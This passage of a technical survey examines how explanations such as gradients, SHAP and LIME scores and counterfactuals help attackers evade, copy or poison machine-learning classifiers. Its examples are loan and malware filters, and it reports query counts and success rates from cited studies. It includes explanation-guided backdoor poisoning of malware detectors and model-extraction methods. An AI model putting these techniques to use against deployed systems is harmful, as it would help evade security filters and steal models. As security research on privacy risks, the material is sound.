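Every flipping set shares at least one feature with every sufficient set. Otherwise, changing the flipping set would leave all the features in some sufficient set unchanged, and their values guarantee the refusal. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every sufficient set, the features outside it contain no sufficient set. Those features cannot guarantee the decision, so some change to the features in the set must reverse it. The minimal flipping sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every sufficient set, and the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every flipping set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved this duality for classifiers in general.

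An attacker who receives every minimal sufficient set can therefore work out every minimal flipping set without another query. A single sufficient set reveals less. If the lender tells the applicant who has nothing that the reason was {job, guarantor}, she knows she must change at least one of the two, but a job alone would not get her the loan. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes adding true but unnecessary conditions to the reason, which would reveal still less.

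*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that a flipping set of k features exists exactly when some adversarial example changes k features, so the duality covers attacks. The duality also holds if changes must stay within a fixed distance.

A flipping set shows only that some change to its features flips the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues define a stronger explanation, which guarantees the new decision and specifies what must stay fixed. For the applicant with a job, savings are enough only while she keeps the job, but a guarantor is enough whatever her other features are. Such an explanation covers a region of inputs, so it gives an attacker more freedom than a single counterfactual does.

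### Why a gradient saves queries

An attacker who has an exact counterfactual needs no more queries for that input. An attacker who sees only labels must first find the boundary's direction. Label-only attacks commonly estimate it by averaging small random steps taken near the boundary, after reversing the steps that don't give the wanted label.

When there are many features, an estimate of the best direction improves slowly as the attacker collects more labels. For a linear classifier with 10,000 features, a step in the direction estimated from 100 labels changes the score about 8% as much as the best step of the same length. With 10,000 labels, this rises to about 62%. A single gradient gives the best direction, so the figure is 100%.

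*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that an attacker usually needs 10,000 to 50,000 queries to move an image into a chosen class when the service returns only labels. Finding the direction in which to change the image is still an active research problem, which *GuidedRay* (September 2026) addresses.

The best measurement of how many queries explanations save an attacker is in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used explanations to attack ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 100 photographs that it classified correctly, and ran a matched attack without explanations. In the label-only test, the attack had to produce an image that ResNet-50 put in a chosen class, within a fixed distance of the original that the researchers found imperceptible. The table gives the share of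 attacks that succeeded within each number of queries.

| What the attacker has | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.7% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| Labels, plus gradients from five stand-in models | 1.7% | 6.8% | 39.0% |
| Labels and input gradients | 61.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Labels and SmoothGrad | 68.8% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Labels and integrated gradients | 23.8% | 57.6% | 76.3% |
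| Labels and gradients without their signs | 1.7% | 8.5% | 55.9% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients average it along a path from a baseline image. The last row is relevant in practice because many heat maps show only absolute values, which indicate how much a pixel matters but not whether to brighten or darken it. At 4,000 queries, removing the signs cut the success rate from 98.3% to 8.5%.

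Quan and colleagues found that explanations close to the gradient cut the number of queries an attacker needed about tenfold, and explanations that gave only absolute values cut it two- to fivefold. LIME helped little. Grad-CAM made the attack worse than having no explanation when the attacker treated its heat map as a gradient. A service that returns scores is easier to attack even without an explanation, but the gradient still helped there. In a separate test that counted any wrong class as a success, the gradient raised the success rate at 1,000 queries from 6.7% to 76.7%.

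Their theory explains some of this pattern. The attacker mixes the explanation into each random step, which reduces the variance of the estimated direction but adds bias if the explanation points away from the true gradient. The bias is proportional to 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two, so it is zero when the explanation is the exact gradient and large when it is a misleading heat map.

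However, the variance formula does not explain a tenfold saving, because it predicts a reduction of only about 19% with the mixture used in the experiments. For a typical photograph, the derivation makes the random part of each step hundreds of times longer than the explanation. The experiments may have used a shorter random part, which would give the explanation much more influence.

How much an explanation saves also depends on the attack used for comparison. The second row of the table shows that stand-in models alone can double the success rate at 8,000 queries. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, a starting pattern computed with a publicly available model cut the average number of queries for a label-only attack on ResNet-50 from 10,522 to 2,350, without any explanation. A gradient therefore leaks less additional information to an attacker who already has a good model of similar images.

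### The fewest queries that could work

Experiments show how many queries known attacks need, but a better attack might need fewer. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a minimum number of queries for attackers who get only yes/no answers. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning method, the distribution of the data and the true labels, but not the training sample. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a plan that specifies a small change for every possible input. The attack succeeds if the plan causes at least half as many errors as an attacker who knew the model exactly could cause.

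Suppose the attack may fail with probability κ. Let P be the highest probability that any one plan, fixed in advance, succeeds against a classifier trained on a random sample. The number of queries q must then satisfy

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

The proof uses the fact that q yes/no answers can form at most 2^q sequences, so the attacker can choose among at most 2^q plans. Each plan works with probability at most P, so the attack succeeds with probability at most 2^q·P, and this bound must be at least 1 − κ. If no plan works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might produce, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries.

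Głuch and Urbanke describe P as measuring the entropy of the decision boundary, meaning how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who has not seen the training sample. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training record, has a very unpredictable boundary because each part depends on a few local records. For one two-dimensional task with such a classifier, Głuch and Urbanke show that an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training sample.

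If the classifier for the same task is a straight line, an attacker can find two points on the boundary with two binary searches, and the number of queries does not grow with the sample size. Ten labels per search narrow the position about a thousandfold, so an explanation of this classifier would save the attacker only around 20 queries. For a neural network with quadratic units and d features, the paper proves that at least order d queries are needed in a simplified version of the problem, and suggests that order d² would be enough.

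Explanations weaken these guarantees because the proof assumes that each reply carries one bit. If each reply carries b bits, q replies can distinguish 2^(bq) cases, and the minimum number of queries falls by a factor of b. A gradient with d entries of 32 bits each carries 32d bits, so a minimum of order d falls to a constant. The theorem then no longer rules out an attack that uses only a few gradients, though this does not prove that a few are enough.

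Even without explanations, the theorem offers little protection against someone who wants to change a single decision. It concerns plans for the whole population, but an applicant probing the bank about her own loan needs to know only the part of the boundary nearest to her.

### Attackers who compute their own explanations

Several attacks use explanations that no service released. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, January 2026) describes an attack on image classifiers by someone with full access to the model. The attack concentrates its changes on the pixels with the largest SHAP scores. The paper compares it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel's value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error.

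The SHAP attack caused more misclassifications than the other attack on three of four image collections: 73% against 52% for animal faces, 60% against 34% for handwritten digits, and 98% against 69% for human faces. It caused fewer on photographs of cats and dogs, 89% against 98%. Both attacks rely on inside knowledge, and the researchers judged by eye how strong each could be without becoming noticeable. They did not run a matched attack without explanations, so the figures do not measure what releasing SHAP scores would add.

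In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) attacked eight malware and image classifiers with existing methods of altering inputs, then repeated the attacks while changing only the features that LIME or SHAP marked as supporting the correct class. Without this guidance, an average of 36% of the altered features worked against the attacker. Guidance lowered that share by about 20 percentage points, and the classifiers' accuracy on the altered inputs fell by a further 13.4 points on average. Four of the five classifiers that used records of program behaviour got every altered input wrong.

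This is good evidence that attributions help an attacker choose what to change. But the researchers altered only the feature lists that the classifiers read. They did not build working malware with those features, which is harder because a change that hides a program can also break it.

Explanations can also help with poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data instead of a finished classifier's input. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) examines this risk for security companies that train on files submitted by the public. The attacker uses SHAP scores to help choose an unusual pattern, then submits harmless files that share it. Antivirus engines correctly label the files harmless, and the classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of safety. Malware that carries the pattern can then get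 through.

An attacker with full access and free choice of features contributed 1% of the 600,000 training files and marked malware with a pattern that used 8 of the 2,351 features. Detection of the marked malware fell below 3%, counting only malware that the clean classifier had caught. In a more realistic test, the attacker could change only 17 features and had to compute SHAP scores from queries alone, and detection fell to about 45%.

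All the strategies that Severi and colleagues compared use SHAP, so their results do not show how much SHAP itself contributed. The attacks did not need the company to release anything, so withholding explanations would not have stopped them, though restricting queries would have hindered the last one.

An attacker can use explanations to deceive a person who checks the classifier's decisions. Vadillo and colleagues point out that an attacker might alter an input so that the classifier gives both a wrong class and a convincing explanation for it. An expert who would have rejected the wrong class without an explanation might then accept it.

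### When changing the decision is the purpose

A defender of explanations can reply that a refused applicant is supposed to learn how to get a different decision. Whether that is good depends on what changes besides the decision when she follows the advice.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming in causal terms. A response to a classifier is improvement if it causes a better true outcome, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome. Suppose the bank tells the applicant to raise her savings from 1 to 1.75. If she spends a year saving the money, she may well become more likely to repay. If she borrows it from her brother for the day of the application, she is no more likely to repay. The bank receives (1, 1.75) either way, so its classifier cannot distinguish them.

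Strategic classification studies this situation as a game. An organisation chooses a classifier, and people then change their features if the benefit justifies the change. If a loan justifies moving a distance of 0.6, every refused applicant within 0.6 of the boundary will move. These applicants are part of the local disagreement at that radius. The simplest models assume that people know the rule, and explanations are one way they learn it.

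If all the movement is gaming, the bank can raise its threshold from 10 to 13, because a step of 0.6 adds at most three points. It then approves the same people it would have approved under the old rule without gaming. But applicants whose honest total was between 10 and 13 now bear the burden of gaming the rule too, to get loans they already deserved.

Even honest improvement can make the classifier less accurate. Suppose the bank approves people who are at least 50% likely to repay, and its estimates are correct. The bank refuses an applicant with a 20% chance of repaying, and such refusals are wrong 20% of the time. She then follows a counterfactual that takes her just to the boundary, and the bank approves her. Such approvals are wrong half the time if her chance of repaying really rises to 50%, and 80% of the time if it stays at 20%.

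*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) calls these the compliant and the defiant case. It finds that offering recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision, lowers accuracy in many common situations, and it argues against adopting recourse widely unless it is reliably beneficial. That standard is strict, because in the compliant case the applicant becomes more creditworthy, a benefit that the error rate does not measure.

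Other researchers try to encourage people to improve. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) designs classifiers that balance accuracy against the incentive to improve. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) instead changes the advice, recommending actions that should improve the true outcome as well as the prediction. It cites earlier work showing that, outside special cases, an organisation cannot fully achieve accurate prediction, incentives for improvement and recovery of the true causal mechanism together. Good advice also requires knowing which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it, and a classifier trained only to predict does not show this.

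The defence is weaker for a malware filter. A malicious program would be useless to its author if it became harmless, so he wants to change only the filter's prediction. But when the filter blocks a harmless program, its developer has as good a reason to ask why as a borrower who was refused a loan. An explanation that helps the developer fix the problem could also help the malware author evade the filter.

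## What gradients and feature scores reveal about the model

The applicant copied the bank's classifier from a single query, using the gradient (3, 4) and one score. Using scores alone took three queries. With d features, it would take d + 1 queries, but one gradient and one score would still be enough.

Many services return a probability p instead of a raw score. If the bank uses the usual logistic formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), a score of −3 becomes a probability of 0.047. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the score multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.045 here, so she receives (0.136, 0.181). Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that an attacker who sees p can divide by p(1 − p) to recover (3, 4).

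### How changes in the gradient locate a network's units

A neural network is not linear, but one common kind consists of linear pieces. Milli and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks, which compute

f(x) = w₁·max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h·max(A_h·x, 0).

Each of the h terms is a hidden unit. Unit i adds w_iA_i to the gradient when A_i·x is positive and adds nothing otherwise. The gradient therefore stays constant until x crosses a plane where some unit i switches on or off, when it jumps by w_iA_i or −w_iA_i, respectively.

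Suppose the bank ignores negative amounts and uses f(x) = 3·max(x₁, 0) + 4·max(x₂, 0). The gradient is (0, 4) at (−1, 1) and (3, 4) at (1, 1), so a unit must switch on somewhere between them. The gradient changes by (3, 0), which shows that this unit depends only on x₁ and has weight 3.

The researchers' algorithm looks for such jumps along a random line through the input space. A binary search finds the first place where the gradient changes and records the jump. The next search starts from there, and the algorithm stops when it has h jumps. Each search takes order log h steps, so the total is order h log h queries. The search can fail if two units switch almost at the same point, but the researchers prove this is unlikely when the search is fine enough.

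A jump alone does not show whether its unit switched on or off. The jump of (3, 0), for example, could come from 3·max(x₁, 0) switching on or from 3·max(−x₁, 0) switching off. A second step determines which occurred by making on the order of h more queries and solving a set of linear equations.

No method can do much better, because the network has h(d + 1) weights and a query that returns a score and a gradient supplies only d + 1 numbers. An attacker therefore needs about h such queries. A query that returns only a score supplies one number, so the attacker needs on the order of dh queries. With 784 features and 100 hidden units, that is about 100 queries with gradients and 78,500 without. Later papers often call score-only queries "label queries", but they return the model's numerical output, which carries more information than a class label.

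An attacker who sees exact scores can also estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes d extra queries for d features. Milli and colleagues prove that their algorithm can recover a network with h hidden units this way from order dh log h scores. An attacker could therefore get the same information from exact scores as from gradient explanations, but would need about d times as many queries.

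The theorem assumes that the vectors A_i have length one, that no two point in the same direction, and that none is a weighted sum of the others. The first two assumptions don't limit which networks the theorem covers, because units can be rescaled or merged to satisfy them. The third rules out networks with more hidden units than features. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can submit any real-valued input and receive exact gradients, and that the network has a single hidden layer whose units have no thresholds. Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question.

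### What gradients saved in experiments

For practical networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a copy to match both the target's outputs and its gradients, by minimising

‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖² + λ·(mismatch between the outputs),

where f is the target and f̂ the copy. They then trained the same kind of copy on outputs alone, with images from the same source, which makes this a fair measure of marginal leakage.

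| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, to reach 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
| Same network design, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 10,000 |

These results date from 2018, and the networks were small even then. The query counts also somewhat overstate the advantage of gradients, since a gradient for an MNIST image has 784 entries for each class, and ten gradients contain thousands of numbers. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. When the attacker guessed the architecture wrong and used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little.

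Gradients helped an attacker more when the attacker had no suitable images. With random noise as queries, a copy of the MNIST convolutional network made from ten gradients reached 84% accuracy, while a copy made from 10,000 outputs without gradients reached 71%.

*MEGEX* (2021) describes an attack for this situation, known as data-free extraction. The attacker trains two networks, a copy and a generator. The generator produces images on which the copy and the target disagree, and the copy learns from the target's answers to them. To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the disagreement ℓ changes with each pixel, which is

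(∂ℓ/∂f̂)·∇f̂(x) + (∂ℓ/∂f)·∇f(x).

The attacker can calculate every part of this except ∇f(x), the target's own gradient. Without explanations he has to estimate it from many extra queries, but a service that explains its decisions with input gradients returns it.

In their review of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack without gradients needed 20 million queries on CIFAR-10 to produce a copy with 81.13% accuracy. MEGEX, which uses gradients, reached that accuracy with 2.5 million queries and 91.61% with 20 million. The networks and training choices were closely matched, so the eightfold reduction in queries is good evidence that gradients help the attacker. But 2.5 million queries is still a lot, and the reviewers caution that the result does not mean every service that returns gradients is easy to copy.

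### When processed gradients help less

Services often process gradients to make them easier to read. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, for example, both average them. Integrated gradients averages along a path from a baseline and also multiplies each entry by the feature's distance from that baseline. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) tested both methods in a follow-up, also titled *MEGEX*.

On CIFAR-10, raw gradients soon gave the attacker an accurate copy of the model. With SmoothGrad, the copies ended at about 60% accuracy when the service averaged 25 noisy gradients and about 40% when it averaged one or ten. Copies made with integrated gradients also ended at about 40%. The attacker would have done better without SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, since the attack that used no explanations reached 81% with the same budget of 20 million queries.

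On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, SmoothGrad worked about as well as raw gradients, and only integrated gradients failed. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, everything worked, even images from an untrained generator, so the explanations can't have contributed much. Miura and colleagues conclude that harder tasks require more exact gradients.

The researchers tried to recover the raw gradient from integrated gradients. With a black image as the baseline, the attacker requests explanations of x and of a slightly brighter version, (1 + α)x, and divides the difference between them by α. In theory, this gives the gradient at x with each entry multiplied by the corresponding pixel's value, a factor that the paper's formula omits. The attempt failed, and the researchers attribute this to the depth of the network, whose linear pieces are too small for any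 practical α to keep (1 + α)x in the same piece as x.

A simpler reason may be that the second explanation gave the attacker no new information. The explanations approximated the path with 50 points, and α was 10⁻⁸. If so small a change leaves the gradient the same at all 50 points, the second explanation equals the first multiplied by 1 + α, and their difference divided by α is the original explanation. A better method might therefore recover more than these figures suggest.

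How much smoothing hinders an attacker depends on how the attacker uses the gradients. In the earlier experiments by Milli and colleagues, SmoothGrad's output was practically as useful to the attacker as the raw gradient. Their attacker had real images and also trained the copy to match the gradients. In MEGEX, the gradient determines which images the generator makes next, so an error in it can spoil later queries as well.

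### Feature scores as a guide to the next query

LIME and SHAP scores are usually further from the gradient. In the loan example, LIME's weights were close to 3 and 4, but that assumed a linear fit to the raw feature values. For tabular data, LIME by default divides each continuous feature into bins, and its weights measure the effect of being in a particular bin. For example, an explanation might show that humidity above 88.5 counted strongly towards the decision.

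In *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023), an attacker uses feature scores to choose his queries when copying a classifier. He starts with a few real records and changes the three or so features that the explanation ranks highest. LIME places each feature's value in a bin, or range, and he moves the value just past the edge of that range. In one example, he lowers the humidity in a query to a crop-recommendation classifier from 91.71 to 88.49. SHAP gives no bins and no direction for the change, so he moves the value both up and down by an amount he chooses. He repeats this with each new record, then trains a model of the same type as the target on all the records and labels he has collected.

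The attack copied simple classifiers with few queries. For a decision tree trained on the Iris flower data, it reached full fidelity after 10 queries, where an earlier attack had needed 246. For a decision tree that predicts incomes from the Adult census data, it reached 93.7% fidelity after 1,000 queries. The earlier attack needed 18,323 queries but recovered the tree exactly. The comparison figures came from other papers with different assumptions, so they do not show how much the explanations contributed.

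AUTOLYCUS did not work on images, because every pixel matters about equally little. With LIME explanations, it could not reach every branch of the large Adult tree. On mushroom data, where every feature is categorical, adding SHAP-guided queries for most types of classifier produced a copy little better than one trained only on the attacker's starting records.

When the researchers added random noise to LIME's bin edges, the attack became slightly stronger because the noise made the queries more varied. This raises a doubt about why the method works, since noise should have weakened the attack if the exact edges held valuable information about the model.

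### Explanations as an extra training target

In another group of attacks, the attacker trains the copy to imitate the target's explanations, without changing how queries are chosen. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the general form, in which the attacker looks for a model that minimises both a loss for wrong predictions and a loss for the distance between its explanations and the target's. The gradient matching by Milli and colleagues is an early example.

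Two models can make the same decision for different reasons. An explanation shows which parts of an image the target model relied on, and a copy that relies on the same parts should also agree with the target on new images. Oksuz and colleagues single out one attack of this type, by Yan and others, because it compares training on predictions alone with training on predictions and attributions in a single design. The attributions raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were probably smaller because those tasks are easy and left little room for improvement.

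*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) extends the method to graph neural networks, which classify objects such as molecules from their atoms and bonds. Copies trained only on predictions matched the target's predictions reasonably well but its explanations poorly. The new method improved both. Oksuz and colleagues report that fidelity on one molecular dataset rose by 11.59 points over extraction from predictions alone. That gain includes the effect of extra training graphs, which the attack creates using the explanations. The size of the gain varied with the type of network and explanation.

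In another attack by Yan and others, the target returned no explanations, but the attacker computed his own and kept part of this benefit.

### Separating the ranking from the bin edges

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of the AUTOLYCUS attack make it effective. A LIME explanation gives the attack a ranking of the features and a set of bin edges, while SHAP gives it only a ranking. The researchers switched the ranking and the bin edges each on and off while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. They used six tabular datasets and five types of classifier: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, they drew ten random splits of the data and trained a new target model on each. The attacker had 1,000 queries, or 100 for the small breast cancer dataset.

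To test whether the rankings helped, the researchers compared them with picking features at random. On average, following the SHAP ranking changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35), and following the LIME ranking changed it by −0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18). The effect varied widely between targets. On the mushroom data, SHAP rankings raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees but lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression. The researchers found no rule that predicts which targets a ranking will help against.

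When the attacker changed features to one unit beyond the bin edge, fidelity was 6.66 points higher on average than when it changed the same features by one unit from their current value. The gains ranged from 15 to 41 points on the crop data, where all seven features are continuous. They were mostly small on data with only categorical features, since an "edge" between categories numbered 2 and 3 has no meaning.

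This leak is less serious than it looks because, by default, LIME places the edges at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each feature in its background data. If a quarter of the bank's past applicants had savings below 0.8, LIME would put an edge at 0.8 whatever weights the bank used. The edges describe the applicants, and anyone with similar records can estimate them.

Magara and colleagues tested this on the 12 combinations where the edges had helped most reliably. They replaced the service's edges with ones the attacker computed from his own data, a tenth of each dataset. The service's edges were 0.71 points worse on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The attacker needed less data than that. For logistic regression on the crop data, edges computed from one record per class raised fidelity by 40.7 points, against 40.9 for the service's own. One record per class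 was not enough for handwritten digits, where it raised fidelity by 12.9 points, against 18.6.

The service's edges helped the attacker more than his own did when his data covered few of the classes. With records from only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges were better in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. An attacker with such limited data learns something from the explanation that he could not work out himself, but what he learns is about the population. His own edges still gained him 20.4 points over having none.

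The researchers then built an attack, also called Cutpurse, that uses no explanations. It computes its own bin edges and picks features at random. It also generates varied records to reach parts of the input space far from its starting points, and searches for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between records with different labels. The table gives each attack's fidelity in per cent.

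| What the attacker uses | Mean of all 30 combinations | Crop data, logistic regression | Nursery-school data, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no bin edges | 68.8 | 38.9 | 69.0 |
| Service's ranking | 69.6 | 39.5 | 80.5 |
| Service's ranking and bin edges (AUTOLYCUS) | 76.3 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
| Random features, own bin edges | 76.8 | 82.3 | 76.5 |
| Cutpurse | 80.1 | 91.6 | 71.0 |

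On the four datasets with continuous features, Cutpurse beat AUTOLYCUS by 7.0 points, but that gap reflects a better attack rather than the value of explanations. The third and fourth rows are more relevant to marginal leakage because they compare the same basic attack with and without anything from the service. They differ by 0.46 points on average, with an interval from −1.25 to +2.19. On purely categorical data, Cutpurse was 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS, and the last column shows a case where the service's ranking helped.

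### What the attacker could not get as cheaply elsewhere

These results support the view that an explanation leaks information about a model only if it reveals something specific to that model that would take more queries to learn from predictions. LIME's default bin edges are not specific to the model, since two quite different classifiers with the same background data would have the same edges. A gradient is specific to the model, and estimating it from predictions takes about d queries, where d is the number of features. Releasing it therefore leaks information when there are many features, but for the bank's two features it saves only two queries, which hardly matters.

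SHAP scores are harder to assess, because AUTOLYCUS uses only their order and discards their values. Suppose the bank explains its raw scores with SHAP and keeps the baseline secret. The applicant asks about (1, 1) and gets SHAP scores of −3 and −4, then asks about (3, 3) and gets 3 and 4. Each feature rose by 2, and the SHAP scores rose by 6 and 8, so the weights are 3 and 4. Two explanations would reveal a linear model's weights this way even if it had 100 features, whereas the model's raw scores alone would take 101 queries. The finding that rankings give no systematic advantage therefore doesn't show that SHAP values are safe to release. Magara and colleagues note the same limit of their own test, which did not cover other uses of the values, such as deciding how far to move a feature.

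The experiments used tabular data and mostly the default settings of LIME and SHAP. One check used a version of LIME that places its bin edges using the model's predictions, and the attacker's own edges again did about as well as the service's. The target models returned class probabilities as well as labels. The attacker had some real records from the right population and trained a copy of the same type as the target. The researchers do not extend their conclusions to neural networks, data with very many features or other kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals, for example, depend on where the model's decision boundary lies, so an attacker cannot compute them from background data alone.

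## What counterfactual explanations reveal about the model

In the loan example, the applicant can copy the bank's rule from a single counterfactual, the nearest one in straight-line distance. The step from (1, 1) to (1.36, 1.48) gives her the weights up to scale, (0.36, 0.48). The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so the matching threshold is 0.36 × 1.36 + 0.48 × 1.48 = 1.2. The rule 0.36x₁ + 0.48x₂ ≥ 1.2 approves exactly the same people as the bank's rule, 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 10. She can now reproduce every decision the bank makes, but not its scores, because she doesn't know their scale.

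With the sum of absolute changes, the answer is (1, 1.75), from which she learns only one point on the boundary and that savings weigh at least as much as income. Any line through (1, 1.75) that rises or falls by no more than 45 degrees fits this answer. She can therefore tell that the bank would approve (1.5, 2.5), but not whether it would approve (2, 2).

### How the distance function changes the number of queries

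*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) derives how many counterfactuals an attacker needs to copy a linear classifier under any distance that comes from a norm. The proofs use the conditions that any nearest point must satisfy, but a geometric argument gives the same answer. Every input closer to the query than its counterfactual gets the same decision as the query, so these inputs form a ball that touches the decision boundary at the counterfactual without crossing it.

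Under straight-line distance the ball is round, and only one flat boundary can touch it at a given point. The same holds for every differentiable norm, meaning one whose ball has no corners or edges. One counterfactual then gives the weights up to scale, through the gradient of the norm at the step. The attacker must know which norm the service uses. If the bank measured distance by cubing the changes, adding them and taking the cube root, the step would be (0.39, 0.45), and the applicant would have to square both entries to get the ratio of 3 to 4.

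If the bank measures distance by adding up the absolute changes, the ball is a diamond, and the boundary usually touches it at a corner. Many lines pass through a corner without entering the diamond, so one counterfactual does not determine the boundary's direction. The same problem arises if the bank uses the largest change in any one feature, which makes the ball a square.

Otto and colleagues show that, for norms of this kind, d + 1 counterfactuals are enough to determine the boundary of a model with d features. Each counterfactual is a point on the boundary, and d points determine the boundary as long as none is redundant. Some can easily be redundant. If the bank always changes only savings, for example, two applicants with the same income get the same counterfactual. The attacker therefore uses the first query to learn the direction in which the service moves inputs, then picks d more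 queries that are linearly independent and include that direction. The paper proves that the resulting counterfactuals are also linearly independent unless one of them is the zero vector. In that case the threshold is zero, and one fewer point is enough.

In the loan example, the applicant learns from the first answer that the bank's counterfactuals change savings. She next asks about (0, 1), which has a different income, and gets (0, 2.5). The bank's boundary is the line through this point and the first answer, (1, 1.75). She needed two queries, one fewer than the bound, because the first answer also gave her a point on the boundary. An attacker can use one fewer query in the same way with any number of features.

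The table compares the number of queries needed to copy a linear classifier with 100 features. The last row assumes that the attacker finds 100 boundary points by repeated halving, using ten labels for each.

| What the service returns | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Label and nearest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 |
| Label and nearest counterfactual, sum of absolute changes | 101 at most |
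| Exact score | 101 |
| Label only | About 1,000, for an approximate copy |

Counterfactuals based on absolute changes leak almost no additional information when a service already publishes exact scores, but they reduce the number of queries an attacker needs by about 90% when the service returns only labels.

A counterfactual on the boundary is fragile because the bank will refuse the applicant again if she ends up with slightly less savings than planned. A robust counterfactual leaves a margin, so every input within a chosen distance of it also gets the new decision. With straight-line distance and a margin of 0.5, the applicant receives (1.66, 1.88). The step to this point is still in the direction of the weights, and if she knows the margin, she can move back 0.5 along it to find the boundary.

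Otto and colleagues prove that an attacker needs as many counterfactual queries against robust counterfactuals as against ordinary ones, plus an equal number of label queries to learn which way to move back. They conclude that robustness adds a layer of privacy, but the added protection seems slight because a service that explains a decision normally returns the decision too.

Keeping the margin secret would not help much either. If the applicant sends (1.66, 1.88) as a new query, the bank returns (1.06, 1.08), and the midpoint of the two, (1.36, 1.48), is on the boundary. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) prove in *DualCF* that the midpoint lies on the boundary for linear classifiers when the service searches for a counterfactual that reaches an undisclosed probability instead of stopping at the boundary.

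### Labels that follow from answers already given

Sometimes an attacker has past decisions but can't send more queries. For linear classifiers, Otto and colleagues show how to find every input whose label those decisions already determine. Given a new input x, the attacker searches all the linear rules that agree with the known decisions for the one that gives x the highest score. If even that rule doesn't approve x, the classifier will reject it.

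This is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. An equivalent form is easier to picture. The bank must refuse x if there are numbers uᵢ ≥ 0 such that

x = Σ uᵢxᵢ (refused) − Σ uᵢxᵢ (approved), with Σ uᵢ (refused) − Σ uᵢ (approved) = 1.

Suppose the bank refused (1, 1) and approved (2, 2). It must also refuse (0, 0), because (1, 1) lies halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 2), and a linear rule that approved both ends would approve the middle. The region where refusal is certain therefore extends beyond the area between the known refusals.

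Counterfactuals add two facts to the programme: every point in the ball around the query has the query's label, and the counterfactual lies on the decision boundary. This makes it a conic programme, which is harder to solve but still practical. This is how the applicant could know about (1.5, 2.5) after a single answer.

Applicants could also pool their letters and copy the model the same way. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that this can protect people, because they can estimate their chances before handing over their data or making an application that lowers their credit score.

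### Rounding, limits and fixed features

The guarantees assume that answers are exact and that the service accepts any real-valued input. Suppose the bank rounds its counterfactual to (1.4, 1.5). The step becomes (0.4, 0.5), and the applicant estimates the ratio of the weights as 4 to 5 instead of 3 to 4. If the service accepts extreme inputs, she can mostly undo the rounding error. From (−9, −9), the rounded answer is (−0.2, 2.7), which gives a ratio of 0.752, very close to the true 0.75. She can't submit that input if the bank rejects negative incomes.

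Otto and colleagues leave out categorical features and features that the service may not change, such as age. The counterfactual never changes a fixed feature, so it doesn't reveal that feature's weight. But an attacker can resend the query with a different age and see where the boundary has moved. For a linear classifier with straight-line distance and m fixed features, the attacker needs only m extra queries. Fixing features therefore protects much better against a real customer, who can't change her age between applications, than against someone who invents records.

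### Training a copy on counterfactuals

Neural networks have too many parameters for this kind of algebra. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) instead sent records to the service, collected each one's label and counterfactual, and trained a copy on both. Their targets were small neural networks, and the tool DiCE produced the counterfactuals. The table shows the copies' fidelity for a classifier that uses the Adult census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.

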